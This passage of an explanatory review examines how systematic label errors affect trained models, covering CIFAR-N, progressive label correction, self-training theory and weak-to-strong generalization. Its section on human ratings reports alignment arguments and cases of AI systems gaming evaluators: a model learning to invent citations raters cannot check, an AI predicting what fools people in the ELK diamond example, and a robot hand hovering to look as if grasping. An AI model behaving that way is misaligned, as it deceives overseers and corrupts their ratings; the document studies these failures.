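| 20% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 88.5% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| 40% | 65.8% | 80.7% | 75.7% | 83.0% |

With standard training on MNIST, the test error rises from 6% to 34%, almost in step with the share of wrong labels, as the pessimistic view predicts. Under uniform noise, by contrast, the small MNIST network of Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues still scored 98% with half the labels wrong.

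Still, the comparison rather favours the pessimists. The errors came from a network's own confusions, so a similar network was bound to be prone to them. The procedure also relabels all of the most confusable images, so the wrong label is probably the majority label among images of that kind.

The corrected columns are evidence against a strong form of the view, in which the network simply learns the error. When Chen and colleagues followed individual mislabelled images, the probability of the true class often rose and fell several times before the network settled on the wrong label. Their method uses this signal about the true class. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, it raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 70.6%.

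### Errors by human annotators

Clothing1M takes its labels from web text, whereas the CIFAR-N labels come from people asked to classify pictures. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* collected them from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers labelled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. The "worst" set has a higher error rate because it uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one. Each CIFAR-100 image was labelled by one worker, and 40% of those labels were wrong.

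The mistakes were far from uniform. In CIFAR-10, workers mostly confused trucks with automobiles and animals with other animals. In CIFAR-100, they put about a fifth of the snakes and worms in each other's class. The most common label was wrong for three CIFAR-100 classes (pine trees, shrews and streetcars), so a model that learned the most common label for these classes would be wrong however much data it had.

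Workers can confuse some classes more often than others without their errors depending on the individual image. To test for such dependence, the researchers sorted the images of each true class into five clusters, using features from a network trained on correct labels. They compared the workers' labels with artificial labels that had the same average error rates for each class. The artificial errors were spread almost evenly over the clusters, unlike the human errors. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 10⁻³⁶ in a statistical test. The exponent isn't reliable because the test repeats its measurements on altered copies of the same images, but the human errors were clearly less evenly spread.

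They also measured how much this dependence lowers test accuracy. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network gained when it trained on the artificial labels instead of the human ones. A negative number means the human labels gave higher accuracy.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, majority vote | CIFAR-10, worst set | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.4 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
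| Correction with an estimated transition matrix | 4.3 | 7.1 | −0.1 |
| Early-learning regularization | −0.8 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| DivideMix | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The pattern of the errors clearly matters for standard training on CIFAR-10, where the gap for a single worker's labels was between 4.5 and 6 points. The worst set overstates the problem somewhat because it turns an occasional mistake about an image into a certain one. Correcting for class-wide error rates removes little of the gap on CIFAR-10, which is expected if the errors vary within each class. But the gap is small on CIFAR-100, and it nearly vanishes or reverses for early-learning regularization and DivideMix, which both rely on the network's own predictions. Human errors therefore harm standard training more than random ones, but B's errors are harder to overcome.

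One reason is that these errors seldom outnumber the correct labels, as the estimate by Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues suggested. Another is that some of the "errors" are not errors. CIFAR-100 contains pictures of a man holding up a flatfish, which are officially labelled "flatfish" but which workers tended to label "man". A network that learns the workers' answer has learned a different convention about which object to name, but nothing false about what is in the picture.

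Artificial feature-dependent noise may not resemble human mistakes. A common method derives the error probabilities from random directions in the space of image features, and Ma and colleagues doubt that this resembles the mistakes of medical experts. Islam and colleagues tested two ways of generating such noise by comparing the resulting labels with CIFAR10-H, a record of how people disagree about CIFAR-10 images. Labels from their own method, which degrades the images, were consistently closer to the human labels than those from an older method, and the difference grew with the noise rate. Experiments with the older kind of noise may therefore overstate or understate the harm from real annotators' mistakes.

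There is also evidence that models can be uncertain about errors that a noise source repeats. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) examines datasets whose items are linked in a network. The researchers generated each type of noise ten times. Uniform noise affected items within a class at random, while noise generated with the help of a language model affected the same items repeatedly. Collecting fresh labels from such a source would not cancel its errors. Yet models were more uncertain about the items that the noise affected most often. These items are probably ambiguous, so similar ones carry a mixture of labels. Under the pessimistic argument, models should be highly confident only where similar inputs carry the same wrong label, as B's "cheap" reviews do.

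### Human ratings of AI systems

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, make a similar argument. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which serve as labels. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argued that the best explanation of their ratings therefore also predicts the errors, and concluded that a system that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximised them would be fatal.

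A classifier that has learned B's rule is wrong about whatever "cheap" reviews it happens to receive, but a system that searches for highly rated answers will favour those that raters mistakenly rate highly. Even a rare rating error can therefore dominate its behaviour.

Commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis on the forum LessWrong, discuss an example from a 2015 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A system that labels videos might predict what a person would answer, or it might model how descriptions correspond to videos. The two methods agree on ordinary videos, but if a video consists of a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, a system that predicts people's answers may say "apple". It is not obvious from the labels which method training produces. Christiano expected a search for short programs to find the predictor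 of people, and a search for small circuits to find the model of the videos. How easily a system learns an error thus depends on what counts as simple for that system.

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu developed the worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security camera will show. Its developers train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using answers from people who judge by the video. If a thief has placed a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, people will say the diamond is there. As long as people judge correctly, a model that answers from its own information about the diamond fits the training answers as well as one that predicts what a person would conclude. Once the training answers include cases that fooled people, the model that predicts their conclusions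 fits better.

In the comments on the dialogue, John Wentworth took Yudkowsky's side and described how this could happen with language models. If raters share a common false belief, they will reward a model for repeating it, even if the model was trained on enough expert work to give the correct answer. If they like detailed citations but have no time to check them, the model will learn to invent citations. These cases were hypothetical, but he also cited a real one, in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it looked to human raters as if it were grasping the ball.

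Davis replied that the robot had learned its behaviour from ratings alone. A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and the ratings adjust it only slightly, often with a penalty for moving far from the original model. He pointed to a 2020 experiment on summaries in which people preferred the results when the penalty was weakened a little, but found them worse when it was weakened further. Wentworth answered that a model trained on internet text has learned a great deal about people, so their errors should be easier for it to learn. The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because the model was exploiting flaws in a second model that predicted the ratings. The raters themselves still noticed that the summaries had got worse.

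### Whether robustness to label noise refutes the claim

Davis's dialogue raises the objection to item 20 that biased ratings should only slightly lower an AI system's performance. Rolnick and colleagues' network learned to read digits from twenty noisy labels for each correct one, even when the errors favoured a particular wrong digit.

In a longer forum exchange that followed, a sceptic of item 20 offered the same paper as evidence that the problem is not an obvious lethality. A defender of Yudkowsky's claim replied that the correct digit had remained the most common label throughout the experiment. At the upper limit, where one wrong digit was equally common, accuracy had dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%. The defender read the result as support for item 20, because it implies that a network will learn the wrong answer wherever raters give it more often than the right one, but thought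 the experiment only weakly relevant either way.

The sceptic objected that "often wrong, but not mostly" also describes a predictable error, and that the effects of such an error should have grown steadily as the bias did. The defender replied that if 20% of the 1s are labelled "7", a network should learn to give "7" a probability of about 20% for images of 1s. Accuracy counts only the most probable digit, so accuracy on the 1s should hardly change until the two labels are equally common, then drop to one half, and fall to almost zero once "7" is more common.

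On this account, only the leading label matters, so accuracy should stay flat as long as the correct label leads, and accuracy measured on a network's top five guesses should not fall at all. The sceptic pointed out that this prediction partly fails, because some of the accuracy curves in the paper fall well before any tie.

Another commenter suggested, probably correctly, that the reason is a lack of data. The defender's prediction holds for a network trained on the exact label frequencies. In a finite sample, the wrong label can lead by chance. Suppose that 30% of similar images have the correct label and 25% have one particular wrong label. In a sample of 100 such images, the wrong label will outnumber the correct one nearly a quarter of the time, and in a sample of 1,000, less than 2% of the time. Accuracy should therefore start to fall before the two labels tie, but later in larger datasets.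 This fits the finding by Rolnick and colleagues that noisier labels require more data.

The majority-label reply therefore survives the objection, but it shows less than the defender first claimed. The experiment never made a wrong label more common than the right one, so its results can neither confirm nor refute a claim about such cases. The errors also depended only on the digit. As the sceptic rightly pointed out, if every 1 were labelled "7", a network that answered "7" would have learned to recognise 1s perfectly well under another name. Labeller B's errors are different because they split a true class in two and merge one part with the other class, and renaming the outputs would not undo that.

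The sceptic accepted that labelling mistakes would make some things go wrong and disputed only that they were plainly fatal. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often raters give the same wrong answer to inputs that a model can recognise as alike. This happens a great deal in Clothing1M and much less among the CIFAR-N annotators. Neither dataset involves people judging the work of an AI system that knows more than they do, which is the case Yudkowsky and Christiano have in mind.

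## The view that confident self-training can repair feature-dependent errors

Many researchers take a position between these two. They accept that label errors often follow a pattern but expect a good model to correct a large share of them, because it learns mostly from correctly labelled inputs and can apply what it learns to similar inputs with wrong labels. The small gaps that DivideMix and early-learning regularization left between human and random errors on CIFAR-N fit this view. Theorems also support it, but each relies on assumptions about where the correct labels are. Whether self-training can repair errors like labeller B's depends on whether those assumptions hold.

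### Working inwards from the clear cases

In *progressive label correction*, a network's confident predictions replace the labels they contradict. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, designed the method for errors that occur mainly on ambiguous inputs. With two classes, an input is clear if η(x), the probability that it is truly positive, is near 0 or 1, and ambiguous if η(x) is near one half. With ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) again standing for the chances that a positive and a negative input get the wrong label, the errors must satisfy

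ρ₊(x) ≤ c₁[1 − η(x)]^(1 + c₂) wherever η(x) ≥ ½ + t₀, and

ρ₋(x) ≤ c₁ η(x)^(1 + c₂) wherever η(x) ≤ ½ − t₀,

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂ and a margin t₀ between 0 and ½. Zhang and colleagues call this *polynomial margin diminishing* noise. Take c₁ = c₂ = 1 and t₀ = 0.2. If an input is 80% likely to be positive, a true positive there may get the wrong label at most 4% of the time, and at 95% the limit is 0.25%. Where η(x) is between 0.3 and 0.7, there is no limit at all, and every label may be wrong.

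The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels for a few rounds, before it starts to memorise them.
2. Flip every label that the network confidently disputes. If f(x) is the network's probability for "positive", this means that f(x) favours the other label and lies at least θ away from one half.
3. Retrain on the corrected labels, and repeat step 2 until no more labels change.
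4. Lower θ slightly and return to step 2, until θ reaches a fixed minimum.

With more than two classes, the algorithm compares the network's highest probability with its probability for the current label.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the final network agrees with the best possible classifier on at least 1 − 3c*ε of all inputs. The constants come from two further assumptions. One limits how far the network's probability can be from the true one:

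|f(x) − η(x)| ≤ α W(x) + ε,

where W(x) is the share of labels that differ from the best classifier's prediction, among inputs at least as clear as x. The other assumption is that the data contain inputs of every degree of clarity, with a density that never exceeds c* and never drops to zero. If clear and ambiguous inputs are equally common, c* is 2, so an ε of 0.01 guarantees 94% agreement.

The proof starts from the clearest inputs. If the labels are correct for all inputs above a certain level of clarity, then W(x) is still close to zero for an input slightly below that level, so f(x) is close to η(x) and on the same side of one half. The algorithm can therefore use the network's prediction for this input too, and the region with correct labels grows by at least a fixed factor in each round. It stops growing only where η(x) is within 3ε of one half, because the approximation error could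 change the predicted class there.

This argument depends on nearly clean labels far from the boundary between the classes, which labeller B does not provide. Any reader can tell that the 1,000 favourable "cheap" reviews are positive, so η(x) is 1 and under the formula none should be mislabelled, yet B mislabels them all. Once a network has learned B's rule, its predictions agree with these labels, so the algorithm flips none of them. Taken literally, the formula excludes even labeller A, whose random errors are just as common where the true class is certain. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe such noise as a special case of their family, and their method handles it well in practice.

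The assumption about f(x) is also stronger than it seems. Errors on ambiguous inputs may follow any pattern, but a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would learn that pattern, and f(x) would then approach the noisy probability η'(x) instead of η(x). The assumption largely rules this out, because the limit on the network's error at x does not depend on the labels of inputs less clear than x. In effect, the theorem requires the network to generalize from clear inputs to ambiguous ones, whatever the labels of the ambiguous ones.

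Zhang and colleagues first trained a network on the correct labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then changed some labels from the network's most probable class to its second most probable, more often when the two probabilities were close. The table shows the results for one of their three noise formulas, with and without added uniform noise, and for three datasets with real label errors.

| Dataset and errors | Standard training | Progressive correction |
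|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 35% feature-dependent | 78.1% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% feature-dependent | 42.0% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10, feature-dependent plus 60% uniform | 64.3% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 35% feature-dependent | 57.7% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 70% feature-dependent | 39.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, feature-dependent plus 60% uniform | 36.0% | 51.7% |
| Clothing1M (clothing photographs) | 68.9% | 74.0% |
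| Food-101N (food photographs from the web) | 81.7% | 85.3% |
| ANIMAL-10N (animals that look alike) | 79.4% | 83.4% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 almost disappears when 70% of the labels are wrong. This is expected because nearly all the wrong labels are the same second choice, and a typical image is more likely to have that label than the right one. The 6.6-point gain on CIFAR-100 at the same error rate is harder to explain. On both datasets, the method helps most when much of the noise is uniform, which suggests that a good part of the error it removes is random.

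The Clothing1M result is the best evidence for this view, because an ordinary network can predict more than half of the wrong labels in that dataset. Progressive correction raised accuracy on it by five points without training on any trusted labels. But it beat the best competing method by only half a point, and about a quarter of its predictions were still wrong.

### Correct neighbours that outvote wrong labels

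According to a second argument, self-training can repair errors even on clear inputs, as long as enough similar inputs have correct labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) defines two inputs as neighbours if small changes, such as cropping a picture differently, can make them identical. One classifier provides pseudo-labels, and a new classifier trains on them with a penalty for changing its prediction when an input changes slightly. The penalty spreads predictions from neighbour to neighbour.

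The central assumption is *expansion*. A class has (a, c)-expansion if every set V that contains at most a share a of the class satisfies

P(N(V)) ≥ min{c P(V), 1},

where N(V) consists of V and all its neighbours, and P is the share of the class that a set contains. Any small group of inputs must therefore have a neighbourhood at least c times its own size. Wei and colleagues require c to be above 3 and fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class to be wrong. Neighbours must also nearly always belong to the same class.

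To see why this helps, suppose that 500 of 5,000 positive reviews have the pseudo-label "negative" and that c is 5. Consider a classifier that always gives neighbours the same label and repeats the wrong label on 200 of the 500. Together with their neighbours, these 200 make up at least 1,000 positive reviews, and the classifier must label them all negative. At most 500 of them have wrong pseudo-labels, so the classifier contradicts at least 500 correct ones. It also contradicts the 300 wrong pseudo-labels that it does not repeat, which brings the total to at least 800. A classifier that gets every review right contradicts only 500, so it fits the pseudo-labels better. By the same calculation, any such classifier that repeats more than 125 of the mistakes fits the pseudo-labels worse than one that gets every review right.

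The general bound for the new classifier is

error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × (error of the pseudo-labels) + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ,

where μ is the share of inputs whose true class could change under the allowed alterations. If the expansion factor is larger than one divided by the highest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class, the smaller number takes the place of c. In the example, the guarantee halves the error rate, apart from the μ term. The theorem is about the classifier that minimises the training objective over all possible inputs, and Wei and colleagues derive versions for finite samples separately.

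Expansion also has to hold over all possible inputs, because the examples in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues checked whether this is realistic by searching the output of an image generator. For typical misclassified pictures, they found correctly classified neighbours that were much closer than the nearest pictures in a sample of 100,000. This result makes the assumption plausible for a classifier's scattered mistakes on photographs, but it is weak evidence that the assumption holds for a labeller's systematic mistakes.

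The argument fails if a whole cluster of inputs has wrong labels and no neighbours outside the cluster. The neighbourhood is then the cluster itself, so c is 1 and the bound is infinite. Labeller B's errors affect 20% of positive reviews, well under the limit of a third, but they could easily form such a cluster. If the favourable "cheap" reviews have only one another as neighbours, a classifier that copies B agrees with every label and gives each review the same label as its neighbours. The true classifier contradicts 1,000 labels, so training favours the copy.

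The definition of a neighbour can change this outcome. If replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" is an allowed alteration, every favourable "cheap" review gains a correctly labelled neighbour. With enough such links, c could reach 5, and the new classifier's error rate would then be at most half that of B's labels, apart from the μ term. But someone has to know that the replacement leaves the reviewer's opinion unchanged, and B's labels seem to contradict this.

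### A test with two words

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) extends this argument to labels from simple rules that leave most inputs unlabelled. It also relaxes one of the argument's less realistic requirements. Wei and colleagues' bound is useful only if the classifier's prediction hardly ever changes under any allowed alteration of the input, whereas Lang and colleagues require only that the classifier give most inputs the same prediction as most of their neighbours.

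For inputs of a given class that the rule does label, their bound is

error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × U.

Here D is how often the trained classifier disagrees with the rule, α is the rule's error rate, and U is the share of inputs with unstable predictions. The constant c now measures how well correctly labelled inputs connect to wrongly labelled ones. Without such connections, we could conclude only that the error is at most D + α.

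They tested the theory on film reviews. Their rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. This is similar to labeller B's rule, except that these words usually indicate the correct label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The next table gives the results for reviews that the rule labelled, with the student's highest error across five training runs.

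| True class | Wrong labels from the rule | Measured c | Upper bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The bounds predicted both results. The rule gave no labels to reviews with neither word. On those reviews, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, far better than guessing.

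A student that only counted words could have reproduced the rule exactly by giving large weights to the two words and ignoring the rest, so it would have corrected nothing. With SentenceBERT, the student could correct some errors because reviews with similar meanings have similar representations, whichever words they contain.

However, the researchers needed the true labels to calculate these bounds. To measure c, they had to know which reviews the rule got wrong, and they had GPT-4 write paraphrases that included the correct word. They also used a heuristic to search for the worst-connected sets of reviews, so the true values of c may be lower. The theory explains why a repair worked, but someone who has only the rule's labels can't use it to predict whether a repair will work.

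### Weak-to-strong training

Better features matter even more when the student is a large language model. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed weak-to-strong training as a way to study a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces the people with a small model:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on new inputs become the training labels for the next step.
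2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. For comparison, fine-tune the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* measures how much of the difference between supervisor and ceiling the student makes up:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%. It is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor, and 100% if the student reaches the ceiling despite the wrong labels.

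The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were poorest in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

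Students did copy some errors, because they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points out that a student with unlimited data should imitate its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy on the true labels often started to fall before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

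Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting one another's errors when fine-tuning data are limited, and their tests with altered errors support this. If they are right, most of the supervisors' mistakes were hard for these students to learn, even though they were feature-dependent, since a model computed them from the input.

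### The confidence loss

To discourage imitation, the researchers added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for keeping to its own predictions. Let f(x) be the student's probability for "positive" and f_w(x) the supervisor's. Let f̂(x) be the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. The *confidence loss* is

L = (1 − α) CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α CE(f(x), f̂(x)),

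where CE is the cross-entropy and α sets the weight of the student's own view. This has the same effect as training on a single blended label, (1 − α)f_w(x) + αf̂(x).

Suppose the supervisor gives a review a 0.2 probability of being positive, the student gives it 0.7, and t is 0.5. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.2. With α = 0.75, the blended label is 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.8, so the student becomes more confident in its disagreement. With α = 0.5, the blended label is 0.6, which weakens the student's prediction without reversing it.

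The researchers used a maximum α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α gradually over the first fifth of training to give the student time to learn the task from the supervisor's labels. They also adjusted t so that exactly half of each batch counted as positive. This adjustment requires knowing how common each class is, but it made little difference in most cases.

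The method is a form of self-training in which the student updates its pseudo-labels at every step. Despite its name, it does not select only confident predictions, so a prediction just above the threshold t becomes a pseudo-label of 1, as does a prediction of 0.99.

For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and the benefit of stopping training at the best moment shrank from 15 points to about 5. Small students did slightly worse with this loss than without it, and on some datasets it had little effect or did harm. For reward modelling, the best method was instead to train the models first on the dialogues without preference labels.

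The result depends on the student being right more often than wrong when it disagrees with the supervisor. This is plausible for a large pretrained model on familiar language tasks, where a few examples are often enough to bring out the right answers. But if the student has already learned the supervisor's mistake, its prediction f̂(x) matches the wrong label, and both terms of the loss reinforce the mistake.

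A later paper, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), found that the confidence loss improved students only slightly, though with a much lower α of 0.2. The idea has some theoretical support. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that under cross-entropy training, students are more likely to outperform their supervisors if the students' predictions are less uncertain.

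### Which errors a student copies

Theoretical work since 2025 has tried to identify the errors that pass from supervisor to student. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to features that a model already has. They compare the student with the same model trained on correct labels, and show that the average squared difference between their predictions is approximately

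‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n.

Here y is the list of n true labels. The matrix P_w keeps the part of this list that the weak model can express with its main features, so (I − P_w)y is what the weak model gets wrong. P_s keeps the part of those errors that the strong model can express with its main features. The strong model may memorise other errors in its training data, but they have almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

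Xue and colleagues give an example in which the true label y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The weak model's feature is a noisy version of y, √0.6 y + √0.4 z, where z is unrelated to y and has variance 1. Its best prediction of y is 0.6y + √0.24 z, with an average squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The strong model has y itself as its main feature. When it trains on the weak model's predictions, the z part averages out and it learns 0.6y, so its error on new inputs is only 0.16. It reaches this lower error even though it can use many minor features to fit its training labels almost perfectly.

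If the strong model in this example also has z as a main feature, it can learn 0.6y + √0.24 z exactly and inherits the full error of 0.4. A student therefore needs good features for the truth but does better without good features for whatever misled the supervisor. Labeller B is misled by the word "cheap", which every language model represents.

Xue and colleagues used the size of P_s(I − P_w), which they can estimate without labels, to predict how well students would do with different supervisors. This size correlated strongly with the students' errors in tests with 150 small models of molecules and with 52 language models. It could help someone choose between supervisors, but it doesn't show which of a supervisor's labels are wrong.

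In the example, the student's error is the square of the supervisor's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found the same relationship in two-layer networks with random first layers, for a particular family of target functions. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement could be smaller or disappear.

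*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes three ways in which a student can outperform its teacher. In the simplest, both are linear models with a penalty on large weights. If the teacher's penalty is too small, it fits random noise in its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can filter out some of that noise. If the teacher's penalty is already at or above the best value, a student of the same kind can never do better. In this case the student corrects the teacher's overfitting, which is closer to labeller A's errors than to B's.

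The other two mechanisms rely on pretraining. A student whose features already point towards the right answer can outperform even a teacher with the best possible penalty. A student can also combine an easy skill learned from the teacher with a hard one it already has. Moniri and Hassani's example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, where the teacher supplies vocabulary and grammar and the student supplies the ability to reason. They prove that a single training step can add the easy skill while preserving the hard one, but warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student lose the hard skill.

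In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found a similar danger in a model of image-like data. When data were plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but its performance could decline if training continued. Stopping early therefore matters for weak-to-strong training, as it does for random label noise, and in both cases one needs some correct labels to know when to stop.

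*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a teacher's random variation from its structural deficiencies. In its linear model, the student can filter out much of the random variation, but whatever the teacher can't represent also limits the student, even if the student could have learned it from correct labels. This result seems less hopeful than Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism. The two differ because Moniri and Hassani's student already has the hard skill before it sees the teacher's labels, and it trains on them only briefly.

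A feature like "cheap", which goes with one label in some groups of inputs but misleads in others, is *spuriously correlated* with that label. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proves that a student can still improve on its teacher when the data contain such features. For one part of the error, however, the guarantee holds only if each group is as common in the student's unlabelled data as in the teacher's labelled data. It no longer holds if the teacher's data contain few favourable reviews with the word "cheap" and the student's data contain many.

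## Whether the pattern of errors matters when their number is fixed

If only the number of errors mattered, models trained on the labels of A and B would do equally well. Several research groups have tested this by holding the share of wrong labels constant and changing which labels are wrong. The pattern made a large difference in most of their experiments and almost none in some. At very high error rates, concentrated errors could do less harm than evenly spread ones.

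### Errors that a student can copy exactly

The simplest of these tests appears in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The researchers ran SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers that are right or wrong, through a medium-sized language model. The model turns each question into a long list of numbers, its features. They kept these features fixed and trained only linear classifiers on them. Each weak supervisor was given only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features. It learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled 13,000 others to train the students.

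A student with all the features can copy such a supervisor perfectly by giving zero weight to every feature the supervisor lacked. The students nearly did so. They were hardly more accurate than their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

Next, the researchers took the correct labels and randomly flipped as many as each supervisor had gotten wrong. The students had the same features and the same number of wrong labels as before, but they were now substantially more accurate than the labels.

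A third set of labels combined both kinds of error. The supervisor with 300 features was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers flipped up to 10% of its labels at random. With 10% flipped, about 74% of the labels were right, yet the students' accuracy stayed close to 80%. The students had filtered out the random errors but reproduced the supervisor's.

When fine-tuning whole language models, the researchers tested whether extra random noise would hide a supervisor's mistakes from the student. The noise made the supervisor's labels harder to copy, especially early in training, but it did not make the final student more accurate.

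### Six kinds of error at the same accuracy

Linear classifiers on fixed features are a long way from normal training, so the researchers also fine-tuned large language models on altered labels. For each of three datasets, they measured how often a weak model was wrong and produced six sets of labels with exactly that error rate:

- the weak model's own labels;
- correct labels flipped at random;
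- correct labels flipped on the longest prompts;
- correct labels flipped on the shortest prompts;
- correct labels flipped where a strong model trained on correct labels was least sure;
- correct labels flipped where that strong model was right and most confident.

Students recovered very different shares of the performance gap across these sets, both with ordinary training and with the confidence loss, which rewards a student for keeping to its own predictions.

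During training, students given the weak model's labels often improved for a while before they began to learn its errors. Students learned the errors much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

The errors on long prompts are unusual because each label is the opposite of the truth. To reproduce them, a student has to work out the right answer and reverse it whenever the prompt is long. This is more complicated than labeller B's rule, which ignores the reviewer's opinion once the word "cheap" appears. But a large language model can already work out many of the answers and easily detect prompt length, so the combination was evidently easy to learn.

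The last two sets in the list differ in how many correct answers a student loses by learning an error. Suppose a student learns to answer 100 yes-or-no questions wrongly. It loses about 50 correct answers if it would otherwise have guessed, and 100 if it would otherwise have answered every question correctly. Two sets of labels can therefore contain the same number of errors, equally easy to learn, and still reduce the student's accuracy by different amounts.

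The researchers warn against choosing a convenient kind of error for such tests. Errors from which students generalize well, such as random ones, are very easy to find, but they may have little in common with the mistakes people make when supervising very capable AI systems.

### The same labels with a hint

In the experiments so far, changing how easy the errors were to learn also changed which labels were wrong. The researchers avoided this by adding the weak model's verdict to every prompt, so that a student could match every label by reading one sentence.

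With ordinary training, students recovered an average of 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, they recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. The 4.6% figure has an uncertainty of 10.8 percentage points, so the average benefit may be zero, although the confidence loss helped noticeably on several tasks.

This is the best evidence that learnability matters in its own right, since the wrong labels were the same ones as before. The case is extreme, though, because the added sentence revealed all of the supervisor's labels, right and wrong, and also appeared in the test prompts. Real data rarely reveals a labeller's judgments so completely.

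In experiments without such a clue, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. The same was true on chess puzzles and in reward modelling. If greater ability generally made models worse at copying errors, the problem would shrink as models improved.

The researchers do not draw this conclusion. They expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating human supervisors, and they call this a possible "major disanalogy" between their experiments and the future problem. They also conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating its supervisor will generalize less well. Their caution seems right, because if Wentworth is correct that models trained on human writing find people's errors easy to learn, the trend may reverse when people provide the labels.

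### Errors near and far from a class boundary

Oyen and colleagues varied the location of errors more systematically. They generated points in a plane from up to ten overlapping classes, with 100 training points per class, and trained a small neural network on them. Because they knew the true probability of each class at each point, they could place errors precisely. In one version, points near the boundary between two classes were the most likely to have wrong labels. In another, the errors were mainly on points far from any boundary, where the true class is obvious.

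Errors far from the boundaries did the most harm, and they lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. These errors create new boundaries where the classes were well separated. Oyen and colleagues' summary describes noise that "targets decision boundaries", which is easy to misread as noise near existing boundaries. Errors there mostly shift the boundary a little, and even the best classifier is often wrong about nearby points. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on progressive label correction fits this result, since it allows any errors on ambiguous inputs but very few on clear ones.

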